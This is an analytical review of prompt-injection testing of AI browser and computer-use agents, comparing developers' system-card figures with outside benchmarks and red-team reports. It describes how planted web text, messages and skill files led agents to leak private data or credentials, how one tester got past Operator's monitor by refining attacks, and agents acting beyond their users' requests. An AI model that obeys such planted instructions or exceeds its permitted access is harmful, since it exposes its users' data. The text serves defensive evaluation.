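This comparison probably overstates how well the monitor works. OpenAI updated it after new discoveries in one red-teaming session, raising its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. No developer could retrain an agent that quickly, which is a good reason to have a separate monitor. However, the monitor missed about one attack in five before the update, and that rate may better predict how it would handle an unfamiliar technique.

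The monitor and the model may also fail on the same attacks, because planted text that reads like an ordinary part of the page could get past both. The share of attacks that get past both would then be higher than the roughly 0.3% (23% × 1/77) expected if their failures were independent.

### Claude with safeguards off and on

Anthropic's cards report the same attacks with and without safeguards, which makes the comparison more direct. In the table, "probes" are monitors that inspect incoming content before the model acts on it. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest setting, combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. All the models used extended thinking. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario on the desktop and in coding, and 10 in the browser.

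| Model and surface | Safeguards | Success per attempt, off | Success per attempt, on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, desktop | Mainly classifiers | 17.8% | 9.7% | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, desktop | Probes | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, desktop | Probes | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
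| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, safeguards lowered the share of scenarios an attacker broke within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, the attacker broke one more scenario with probes on than with them off. The difference is probably due to chance, but the result is no evidence that the probes stopped a persistent attacker.

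*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's safeguards a "deployment-level patch" and disputes that they fully compensate for a less robust model. With safeguards on, the persistent desktop attacker succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.3% against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The attacker succeeded about 21.4% of the time against Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with or without safeguards, so Mythos Preview's resistance to that attacker seems to have come from the model itself.

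In the browser, by contrast, safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt more than the newer model did. Adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 cut the rate by a factor of about 400, while moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut it by a factor of about 8.5. On the desktop, the newer model cut the rate by a factor of 13 and probes cut it by a factor of only 1.4. The two models may, however, differ in more than their safety training.

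VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May card, reports a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser with safeguards and the same 31.5% without them. The July card reports 0.08% with auto mode. Both 0.5% and 0.08% are far below 31.5%, but Anthropic may have used different safeguards in May, so the 0.5% may not apply to auto mode.

### Why safeguards help so unequally

The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If an attack in one scenario has a 5% chance of working each time, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. If a monitor halves the chance per attempt to 2.5%, the attacker still succeeds more than 99% of the time. To reduce the attacker's overall chance of success to 10%, the monitor would have to cut the chance per attempt about a hundredfold, to 0.05%. The safeguards for Opus 4.6 roughly halved the success rate per attempt, which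 helps a user who encounters one attack but does little to stop an attacker who can keep trying.

The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because auto mode reduced the success rate of a single attempt far more than probes did. Auto mode checks both incoming content and actions, so an attacker has to get past both checks. In February, Anthropic's classifiers mainly alerted Claude to a suspected attack, and Claude then had to respond correctly. A classifier that blocks the harmful action doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

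The attackers differed too. On the desktop, Gray Swan's Shade tool optimised its attacks against the test scenarios. Anthropic doesn't mention red-teamers working against auto mode in its description of the browser test. An attacker who can see what auto mode blocks might find a harmful action that it permits. The 0% for Opus 5 shows that auto mode stopped a strong set of attacks, but this is weaker evidence than the same result against attackers who had adapted to auto mode.

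Probes also worked better in coding than on the desktop. For Opus 4.8, they cut the attack success rate per attempt by 70% in coding and 28% on the desktop, although the rates without safeguards were almost the same in both settings. In Anthropic's February tests, safeguards cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 by 91% in coding and 40% on the desktop. Coding tools mostly return text, while a desktop agent reads images, where planted instructions may be harder to detect. But Shade had refined its July coding attacks on older models, so those attacks may have been less suited to the models tested.

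The design of the safeguards matters as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the attack success rate in the browser was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic had changed both the classifiers that detect attacks and the way it steers Claude after a detection.

A developer can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, so a low attack success rate means little without the false alarm rate. Anthropic's February update to its browser safeguards cut false alarms in real traffic to a fifteenth of their earlier rate, but slightly more attacks succeeded in testing. For each of three models, attackers broke two more of the 389 scenarios than they had with the previous version. For Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the number rose from one to three. In the Operator example, the same reduction in false alarms would raise the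 share of warnings that are real from about 3% to 31%, giving users much more reason to read them.

The July browser results come without a false alarm rate, so they don't show how much ordinary work auto mode interrupts.

### Which figure applies to a user

The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser, and noted that the rate of zero holds only with auto mode on. Even with auto mode on, the test is too small to rule out a modest risk. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be about 2% despite no failures in the test.

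Many users won't have auto mode on. Without it, Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, runs with only probes, and Anthropic didn't report results for that setting. The protection those users have falls somewhere between the 3.70% and 0% results for Opus 5. Developers who build agents on Anthropic's programming interface may have only the model's own resistance. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8 ships there without the product safeguards, and advised buyers to confirm in writing which figure applies to them.

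### Learned defences and limits on access

Monitors and trained resistance both learn from examples, so neither can guarantee the right response to a new kind of attack. OpenAI acknowledged in the Operator card that many of its safeguards rely on machine learning and that resistance to deliberate attacks remains an open research problem.

Both companies were cautious in late 2025 about their chances of stopping prompt injection. In December, OpenAI compared it to scams aimed at people and judged it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of the problem makes it difficult to offer deterministic guarantees, which hold whatever the attacker tries. Anthropic had written in November that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and that an attack success rate of 1% was still a meaningful risk. Auto mode has since brought the rate below 1% in Anthropic's tests, but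 it is also a learned defence, so OpenAI's point about guarantees still applies.

One response is to assume that the agent will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit what it can do when that happens. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's mailbox can't forward a tax return from it, however persuasive the planted text is. Anthropic warns that injections are particularly dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. A developer can often remove one of these abilities. For example, an agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them.

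OpenAI and Google already offer some limits of this kind. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out when a task doesn't require an account, and otherwise to sign in only to the sites the task needs. Google lets developers remove individual actions, such as clicking, and add one that hands control back to the user.

These limits work only if people set them up correctly, and Claude's unauthorised access to three organisations' systems followed a configuration error. An agent can also leak data through the sites it is allowed to use. For example, an agent restricted to the user's mailbox can still email everything in it to someone else.

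The main objection to strict limits is that they make agents much less useful. OpenAI says the generality that makes browser agents useful also broadens the risks. In its test with the resignation email, the user had asked for an out-of-office reply, so the agent needed access to the same mailbox that the attack exploited. Keeping the agent logged out would have prevented the resignation, but the user would have had to write the reply himself. An agent restricted to three shops can't search the whole web for the cheapest running shoes.

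The objection is strong for tasks that need broad access, where learned defences have to provide most of the protection, but weak for tasks that don't. Many tasks can also be split so that the agent has broad access only briefly. To buy the shoes, a user could have a logged-out agent compare prices across dozens of unfamiliar sites, then start a new session and sign in only to the shop he has chosen. Starting a new session removes anything planted on those sites from the agent's context.

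## What outside testers found about prompt injection

An agent that is logged in to a user's accounts can read whatever those accounts hold. In February 2025, Johann Rehberger, who had earlier captured Operator's standing instructions, showed how an attacker could exploit this. *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, describes how planted text made Operator open the settings of accounts where its user was signed in and pass private details to an outsider, although he had asked it only to look at a web page. Operator disclosed an email address hidden from other members of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and an address and phone number from an account on the travel site Booking.com.

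When Rehberger tried to make Operator press a button that would change an account, it usually stopped and asked in the chat. The exception was early in his testing, when it changed his status on the code-sharing site GitHub without asking, but he couldn't reproduce this. Operator hardly ever asked for confirmation when typing text, and typing was enough for his attack to send the data out. The final-step rule doesn't cover pages like this, which transmit text before anyone presses "submit".

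The injection monitor also paused some attempts, mostly with a general warning that didn't identify the suspicious text. Rehberger waited a few days and tried again with a refined attack, which often worked at first. OpenAI had reported 99% recall for this monitor on 77 attempts from its own red-teaming. Rehberger doesn't say how often his attempts failed, so his post gives no rate to compare with that figure. But it shows that one person could get past the training, the confirmations and the monitor within about two weeks of the launch.

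He sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before he published. By his account, the demonstrations worked quite reliably for roughly two more weeks and then stopped. He didn't know what OpenAI had changed, and he expected other ways around the safeguards to remain.

### Benchmarks from 2025

Benchmarks can measure how often attacks succeed, which a demonstration can't, but they differ in what they count as success. WASP, published in 2025, tests web agents with instructions planted in parts of a site where users can write. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports attack success rates on WASP of 16% to 86%, while Saban reports 0% to 17%. Saban's range covers only attacks that reached the attacker's goal. The higher range presumably covers agents that began to follow the planted instruction, whether or not they finished, since it includes the 58.3% that Saban quotes for Claude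 3.5 Sonnet at an intermediate step.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents attempted the attacker's task and how often they completed it. Its 306 test cases used copies of five platforms. The planted text was visible on the screen, in pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in messages on Messenger and an email service. The attacker knew nothing about the user's request and couldn't revise the text. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each attack had succeeded, and it matched human judgement 95% of the time.

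The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs. "Desktop" means Anthropic's computer-use software, and "browser" means Browser Use, an open-source program that connects models to a browser.

| Platform | Sonnet 3.5, desktop | Sonnet 3.7, desktop | Sonnet 3.7, browser | GPT-5, browser | Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
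| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | 0% | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower desktop rates to Anthropic's training and to a protective layer in its software. Training can't explain the gap for Sonnet 3.7, because the same model was tested in both settings. The protective layer might explain it, but the desktop agents also faced different cases, in which the attacker often needed something from the user's computer. Desktop rates were higher on Messenger, although only 23 of the 306 cases used that platform.

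The GPT-5 and Gemini columns show results for general-purpose models running in third-party software, not for ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which had their own training and safeguards.

The user's request strongly affected whether an agent attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary of them. Replying already involves sending messages, so an attacker's request to send something else looks less out of place. Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions had no consistent effect, whereas a similar warning had lowered Operator's susceptibility from 62% to 47% in OpenAI's test.

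Kuntz and colleagues' desktop benchmark, OS-Harm, tests prompt injection as well as misuse. They found the models they tested fairly vulnerable to its fixed injection attacks. Like the misuse results, these results can't be used to check a developer's score. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) also object in *RedTeamCUA* that injected text can mislead both the agent and the language model that judged OS-Harm's outcomes.

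### Operator with and without an attentive user

Liao and colleagues used programs to check whether attacks had succeeded. They connected a virtual desktop to copies of a file-sharing service, a forum and a chat service, and wrote 864 test cases. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install software by following advice on the forum, where the attacker has posted a comment meant to make the agent delete or leak files on the user's computer. The attacker can write only where ordinary members can. All the attacks follow one pattern, which was written by hand and doesn't change in response to the agent.

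In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the planted text, so that failing to reach that page isn't counted as resisting the attack. An attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | Attack attempted | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 74.4% | 31.2% |
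| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops every flagged attack | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The two Operator rows give lower and upper bounds on how often attacks succeed, depending on how the user responds to its safeguards. For the 7.6%, the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the monitor raised a warning or Operator asked for confirmation while carrying out the attacker's task. For the 30.9%, the simulated user let Operator continue. Even with a perfectly attentive user, the warnings and confirmation requests stopped only about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A user who had grown tired of reviewing these requests would get less protection.

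If the model and the monitor failed independently, OpenAI's numbers would mean that only about 0.3% of injections get past both, which is better protection than Liao and colleagues found. Their test isn't equivalent to OpenAI's because they gave each attack three chances, but that would raise 0.3% to only about 1%. Most of the difference must have another cause, probably attacks unlike those OpenAI had collected.

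A smaller test suggests that the monitor was Operator's main protection. Liao and colleagues took 50 cases in which attacks had worked especially well and had Operator start from the user's request, as it would in real use. Operator reached the planted text in 46 of them. The monitor stopped 30 of those 46 (65%), well below the 99% recall reported in OpenAI's system card. In the other 16, Operator ignored the text six times and stopped to ask for confirmation three times, two attacks failed partway, and five succeeded.

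### When a more capable agent is easier to attack

A later version of the same paper runs these 50 cases on newer Claude models. The attack success rate was 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 48% for Opus 4, 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 83% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for Opus 4.6. On the face of it, Claude got worse for a year and then recovered. The researchers' breakdown of individual runs suggests something else. (The table leaves out Sonnet 4.5 because its listed outcomes add up to only 47.)

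| Model | Cases | Reached the planted text | Tried to follow it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Once they reached the planted text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to follow it 91% of the time and Opus 4.5 tried 89% of the time. Opus 4.5 was better at finding the page and carrying out the planted instructions, which accounts for the rise from 50% to 83%.

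Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had a 50% attack success rate, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 never got lost or failed partway. It recognised the attack in its reasoning in 25 cases and carried it out in the other 25. This is progress in resisting injections that the attack success rates alone don't show.

These rates aren't typical of everyday use, because the researchers chose cases in which attacks had often succeeded against earlier agents. They are still relevant to Anthropic's November 2025 claim that no desktop attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded, even within 200 attempts, when the model reasoned first. In the later outside test, a fixed, handwritten attack succeeded against the same model in 38 of 46 cases. The settings may have differed, including whether the model reasoned at length. But in Anthropic's own retest in February 2026, a stronger attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios,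 which is much closer to the outside result than Anthropic's earlier figure of zero.

### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8

In August 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba and the research group Xlang Lab published scores on the same benchmark for more recent models. Their paper, *Qwen-CUA*, presents their own computer-use model, so they compete with the developers of the other models. Lower is better in every column except the last.

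| Model | File sharing | Chat | Forum | All attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 50.3% | 24.7% | 34.7% | 36.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen-CUA | 27.1% | 7.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 80.7% |

Opus 4.8's score makes the authors' own model look weak, so commercial interest can't easily explain it. The near tie between Qwen-CUA and GPT-5.5 deserves more caution. The paper takes most scores for other companies' models from official reports and says the team produced some itself. It doesn't specify which applies here, or whether an attack was allowed one attempt or three.

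The percentages match whole numbers of cases if each service had 288 of the 864 cases. Opus 4.8 would then have failed in six cases and GPT-5.5 in 135. File sharing would account for 107 of GPT-5.5's failures, or about four in five, so its overall rate understates the risk for a company that uses it to work through shared documents. The low rates for chat are weaker evidence of resistance, because all four models completed fewer than half of the user's tasks in chat, and some attacks may have failed for the same reasons as the tasks.

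GPT-5.5, at 15.6%, did better than Operator did without a user's help (30.9%). This is a closer comparison than Operator's 7.6%, which assumes that the user stops every flagged attack.

Claude seems to have improved a lot since Opus 4.6. Even if all six of Opus 4.8's failures were among the 50 hardest cases, it would have failed 12% of them, compared with 50% for Opus 4.6. This comparison assumes that both papers scored the attacks in the same way.

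However, Liao and colleagues had published the pattern of their attacks. A model could learn to reject that pattern, whether or not its developer meant to train on it, without becoming much better at rejecting others. Anthropic's July test with an adaptive attacker supports this concern. On the desktop, without added safeguards, 7.14% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, about ten times the rate reported in *Qwen-CUA*. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in half of the scenarios.

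### The 793-episode study

Saban's June 2026 benchmark reports no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in 140 episodes, each a single run of a multi-step task. The 95% upper bound on the true rate of successful attacks is 2.6%.

Of the study's 793 episodes, 158 tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The other 635 tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 564 of them on short reading tasks and 71 on longer tasks. Attacks succeeded in about 6.5% of the short-task episodes. Nearly all of those successes came from attacks that persuade an agent to stop before it has finished, which worked in 36.7% of attempts.

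The headline figure leaves out 18 of those 158 episodes, all from one banking task, and they include the only two successful attacks. Saban excluded the task because the account balance on the page no longer matched the answer in the scoring program. That justifies not scoring whether the agent reported the balance correctly, but it has no bearing on whether the agent obeyed the attacker, which each model did once by stopping early. Saban calls the exclusion conservative, although it reduces the number of successful attacks from two to zero. He also reports the result with the task included, 2 of 158.

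Both totals also seem to include a few episodes without any attack. Going by the study's description of each phase, Sonnet 4.6 faced 88 attacks and GPT-5.4 faced 64, and one attack succeeded against each. The combined success rate is 1.3%, with an upper bound of a little under 5%. This is still low, but it comes from a narrow range of tests. The benchmark has 24 multi-step tasks, and two of the main phases used only two or three of them. GPT-5.4 also failed all ten of its email-reply tasks in one phase because it ran out of steps, and an agent that can't finish the user's task may also be unable to carry out an attacker's instructions.

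Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in 24 episodes under four sets of standing instructions, including one that encouraged it to follow notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from training because it didn't depend on the instructions. The encouraging set strengthens this conclusion, since a model without its own resistance should have complied with the attacks. But because every attack failed, the results don't show how much the instructions add to that resistance. A stronger attack might have succeeded under the encouraging instructions and failed under the strict ones.

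The study also tested an automated attacker, with up to five attempts on each of ten combinations of task and attack per model. It failed all 100 times. The attacker was meant to keep changes that earned a higher reward, but the reward was one for success and zero for anything else, and the search ended at the first success. The attacker therefore had no feedback to learn from, and its attempts amounted to random guesses. Saban says a fully trained attacker might do better.

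In a further 50 episodes, he tested the two newer models on Cao and colleagues' published pages. Agents began to do what the attacker wanted in 1 of 30 episodes with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 with planted messages. No agent gave away login details, partly because real login pages blocked them.

Saban misreads the source in comparing these rates with success rates of 51% to 100% for older Claude models. Cao and colleagues report 51% and 100% as the highest rates for desktop and browser agents, respectively, and Sonnet 3.5 had a rate of 0% on one platform. Attempt rates are also a better comparison than success rates. On the three pop-up sites, GPT-5 and Sonnet 3.7 had attempted the attacker's task every time in the browser, so 1 in 30 is a large drop. For planted messages, 5 in 20 is consistent with a true rate from 9% to 49%. Sonnet 3.7's earlier browser rates, 23% on Messenger and 42% in email,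 fall inside that range, so the newer models may be no better at resisting messages.

### Browser and coding tasks

The same two models did much worse in Saban's coding test. Its attacks came in skill files, which contain instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The user asks for something ordinary, such as saving recent changes to a project, and the attacker uses the file to try to make the agent send the project or its passwords to an outsider.

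| Model | Browser attacks that succeeded | Best coding attack | All coding attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 88 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 64 | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 |

Saban takes this as evidence that safety training covers browsing, which researchers have tested heavily, but largely misses coding. One of the three methods worked every time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so given the model's average, the other two must have failed in all 80 episodes. GPT-5.4 was more broadly vulnerable, and attacks succeeded 62% of the time even without the most effective method.

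Saban released 59 coding methods, and these results use three for Claude and six for GPT-5.4. He calls them representative but doesn't explain how he chose them. If he picked methods that had already worked, the coding rates would be too high to compare fairly with the rates for the browser attacks he wrote from other papers' descriptions.

One objection to treating the two settings as alike is that a user loads a skill file so that the agent will follow it, whereas the agent reads a web page while doing a job. Obeying a skill file is therefore usually correct. Saban answers that in both kinds of attack the user is honest and whoever wrote the text is hostile. The danger is the same, but the agent has a harder judgement to make with a skill file, so even training that covered both settings equally might leave a gap.

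Anthropic's figures partly support the objection. The Shade attacker succeeded in about 7% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 in both the coding and desktop settings. Saban's results are a good reason not to rely on a browser score when choosing a coding agent, but they are weaker evidence about how developers distributed their training.

### Whether anyone can repeat the earlier results

Published attack rates are hard to check after a year or two because companies withdraw old models. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target of several well-known papers, but Anthropic retired it first.

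He checked six papers on attacks against agents to see whether the model was still available and whether the researchers had released the exact text of their attacks. He concludes that nobody can reproduce the main results of four of the six, because the model has been retired and the attack text was not released. His table is less clear than this summary. Only WASP has a plain "no" on both questions, and two of the other three are marked "mixed" on model availability.

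Saban's audit is hard to reconcile with the remaining paper, RedTeamCUA. Liao and colleagues print the pattern of their attacks and promise to release their materials once the paper is accepted. Their targets included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Saban elsewhere in his study lists as available. He also says in one place that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still accessible and in another that the whole Claude 3 family is retired.

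Handwritten attacks evidently still work in some settings. They succeeded in 83% of the hard cases against Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6, and a handwritten coding attack beat Sonnet 4.6 every time. These results count against his main argument, which is that high published rates come from computer-optimised attack text and that handwritten attacks no longer work on the best models. The choice of cases matters at least as much as who or what wrote the text.

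Saban's more general recommendation that researchers release their attacks or the program that generates them, and name the exact model, is sound. The same standard would apply to developers. He marks Anthropic's browser test as reproducible only inside the company, and quotes its finding that the share of scenarios broken fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. The 49.36% equals 192 of the 389 scenarios in Anthropic's February browser test, which makes it more likely that the 1.29% comes from that test too.

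### Attackers that learn

Attack rates on newer models depend largely on whether the attacker can adapt. Rates for fixed attacks have fallen, but unevenly. Opus 4.8 had an attack rate of 0.7% and GPT-5.5 had 15.6% on a benchmark where most agents from early 2025 had rates above 30% without help from a user. Saban reports that pop-ups once drew clicks 86% of the time but now rarely work on the two models he tested.

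Attackers that learn have done better than fixed attacks. According to Saban, RL-Hammer used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections that succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TRAP, a set of fixed attacks based on persuasion techniques, succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-5. The tasks differed, so learning may not account for the whole gap between 72% and 13%. Anthropic's two desktop attackers are a better comparison because they faced the same model in the same number of scenarios. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the stronger attacker succeeded about 70 times as often per attempt as the older one.

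Public competitions instead rely on people to devise attacks. The Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks that succeeded in one of these competitions. Outsiders wrote the attacks, but OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests and published the results, so the results are only partly independent. The UK AI Security Institute's published simulations with Astra tested whether the model stayed within its permitted scope, not whether a stranger's text could redirect it.

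### Developers' figures beside outside results

The table pairs developers' claims with the closest outside result for the same model. Percentages are attack success rates unless labeled otherwise.

| Model | Developer's claim | Closest outside result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, model alone | 23% of 31 scenarios | 30.9% of 864 cases, user approves everything (Liao and colleagues) | Roughly agree |
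| Operator, monitor | Caught 76 of 77 attempts | Stopped 30 of 46 hard cases (Liao and colleagues); private data leaked (Embrace the Red) | Conflict |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Better at recognising adversarial prompts, no rate | 0% to 51% by platform (Cao and colleagues) | No figure to compare |
| Claude Opus 4.5, desktop | 0% within 200 attempts (November 2025); 78.6% (February 2026) | 83% of 46 hard cases (Liao and colleagues) | Conflicts with November, fits February |
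| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% per attempt, 78.6% within 200 | 50% of 50 hard cases (Liao and colleagues) | Compatible, different attacks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, browser | 1.29% of scenarios, as Saban quotes it | 1 of 88 attacks (Saban) | Agree, on fairly weak attacks |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% of connector attacks | 1 of 64 browser attacks; 227 of 340 coding attacks (Saban) | Different surfaces |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% of connector attacks | 15.6% of RedTeamCUA attacks (*Qwen-CUA*) | Different surfaces |
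| Claude Opus 4.8, desktop | 7.14% per attempt, 50% within 200 | 0.7% of RedTeamCUA attacks (*Qwen-CUA*) | Different attackers |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Trained to resist injections, no rate for computer use | None of these studies covers them | No comparison |
| Claude Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% per attempt, 7.1% within 200 | None of these studies covers it | No comparison |
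| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of GPT-Red's attacks | None of these studies covers it | No comparison |

OpenAI's change after Rehberger's report is the only response from a developer to any of these outside results that the studies describe.

In both cases where outside results conflicted with the developer's, the developer had found almost no failures, and an outsider using simple attacks found many. Where the developer had reported a substantial failure rate, as OpenAI did for Operator's model and Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, the outside results were broadly similar. A very low failure rate in a developer's own tests therefore needs outside confirmation more than a high one does.

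The table lists very low developer-reported rates for Opus 5 and Astra, but no outside results to compare them with. For Google's agents, the closest evidence is the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Browser Use, where attacks succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the platform. Google made Gemini 2.5 Computer Use by training that model further, so its rate could be much lower. A tester could find out by testing it on Cao and colleagues' public pages and on new ones that no developer has seen.

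## What the system cards leave out

Without outside results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Google's computer-use agents, anyone choosing between them has to rely mainly on what the developers publish. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi says such documents should let an outside reader follow each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

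### Seven things to look for

Suppose a developer writes that it trained an agent to ask before purchases, and that the agent now asks 91% of the time. To check this, a reader would need:

- the training data and its amount, because a test that resembles the training examples partly measures memory
- the written policy, which settles whether adding insurance to the cart without asking counts as a mistake
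- the test set, or at least its size and where the cases came from
- the grader (a person, a program or another model) and how often it is wrong
- the exact version tested, with its settings and safeguards
- the same model's score before the training
- the uncertainty in the score

The table applies this list to one behaviour in each of three cards from 2025. The behaviour is asking for confirmation in the ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use cards, and refusing malicious computer use in the Claude Opus 4 card.

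| | ChatGPT agent | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not described | Only the type of training | Refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Written policy | Examples of actions | Anthropic's usage policy | Examples; developers add instructions |
| Test set | One sentence, no number of cases | Origin of the scenarios, no number | None |
| Grader | Not described, known to make errors | Criteria, no scores | None |
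| Version tested | Named | Named | Relies on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Before and after | Older agents only | Earlier models, in words | None |
| Uncertainty | "An underestimate", no range | No score | No score |

OpenAI's card is the best of them because it at least gives a score that someone could dispute. In the same card, OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities and warns that they can be too narrow for small datasets, but it gives none for confirmations or refusals. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives intervals for its fixed jailbreak test but not for the workplace tests.

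The Claude 4 system card gives no score for malicious computer use, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts 29 pages of alignment assessment in it.

Anthropic disclosed much more about prompt injection a year later. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 card covers four surfaces, gives results with and without safeguards, and reports that the model did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. VentureBeat lists the 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 as a share of attempts in the test with 129 browser environments, without safeguards, which explains where one of that model's two conflicting figures comes from.

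### Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

In its card, Google DeepMind announces results from "some of the internal safety evaluations" but then lists risks and mitigations instead. It names several kinds of testing, including red teaming by specialists and evaluations by people outside the development team, without reporting what any of them found.

Google says it relies on the safety evaluations reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the new model builds on that one. This is fairly reasonable for hate speech, since training a model to click buttons probably changes little about what it is willing to write. The same reasoning fails for confirmations, because Google taught the model to recognise high-stakes actions in further training after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tests of the older model can't show whether that training succeeded.

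Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. When a card appeared, a Google spokesperson said that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family", a practice Google also states in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune foresaw the problem, warning that fine-tuned versions might then get no separate results, although they can behave very differently from the base model. Six months later, Google released its computer-use model, which is one such fine-tuned version.

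Google's card reports capability more carefully than safety. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, it lists Google's model at 88.9% on the official leaderboard and 79.9% in tests by Browserbase, another company. OpenAI's agent scored 87.0% and 61.0%. Google links to its test prompts and environments because computer-use results are sensitive to both. Safety scores would depend on them too, so even a single attack success rate would have needed the same explanation.

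Google also states in the card that the model is outside the scope of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for assessing severe risks. Its reason is that the model can only be used through a tool that controls browsers and mobile interfaces. That is a weak limit, because people can run servers and bank accounts from a browser. But readers would probably have learned little about confirmations or prompt injection from an assessment under the framework. It covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

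### What Google's later documents add

Google DeepMind last updated the Gemini 3.5 Flash card on 19 May 2026, according to its *Model cards* list, which runs to November. The card therefore predates the model's computer-use tool, released in June, and the adversarial training that Quiros announced with it.

*Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card, gives a capability score for computer use, 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, but reports safety scores only as differences from Gemini 3 Flash. The text safety score, for example, is −3.9%, which Google counts as an improvement. If this is a fall in the rate of violations, the rate could have gone from 5% to 1.1% or from 40% to 36.1%. Readers can't look up the starting level in the older card, because Google says it has changed the tests and the results aren't directly comparable. All the automated safety scores concern what the model writes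 or declines to write. For risks and mitigations, Google refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

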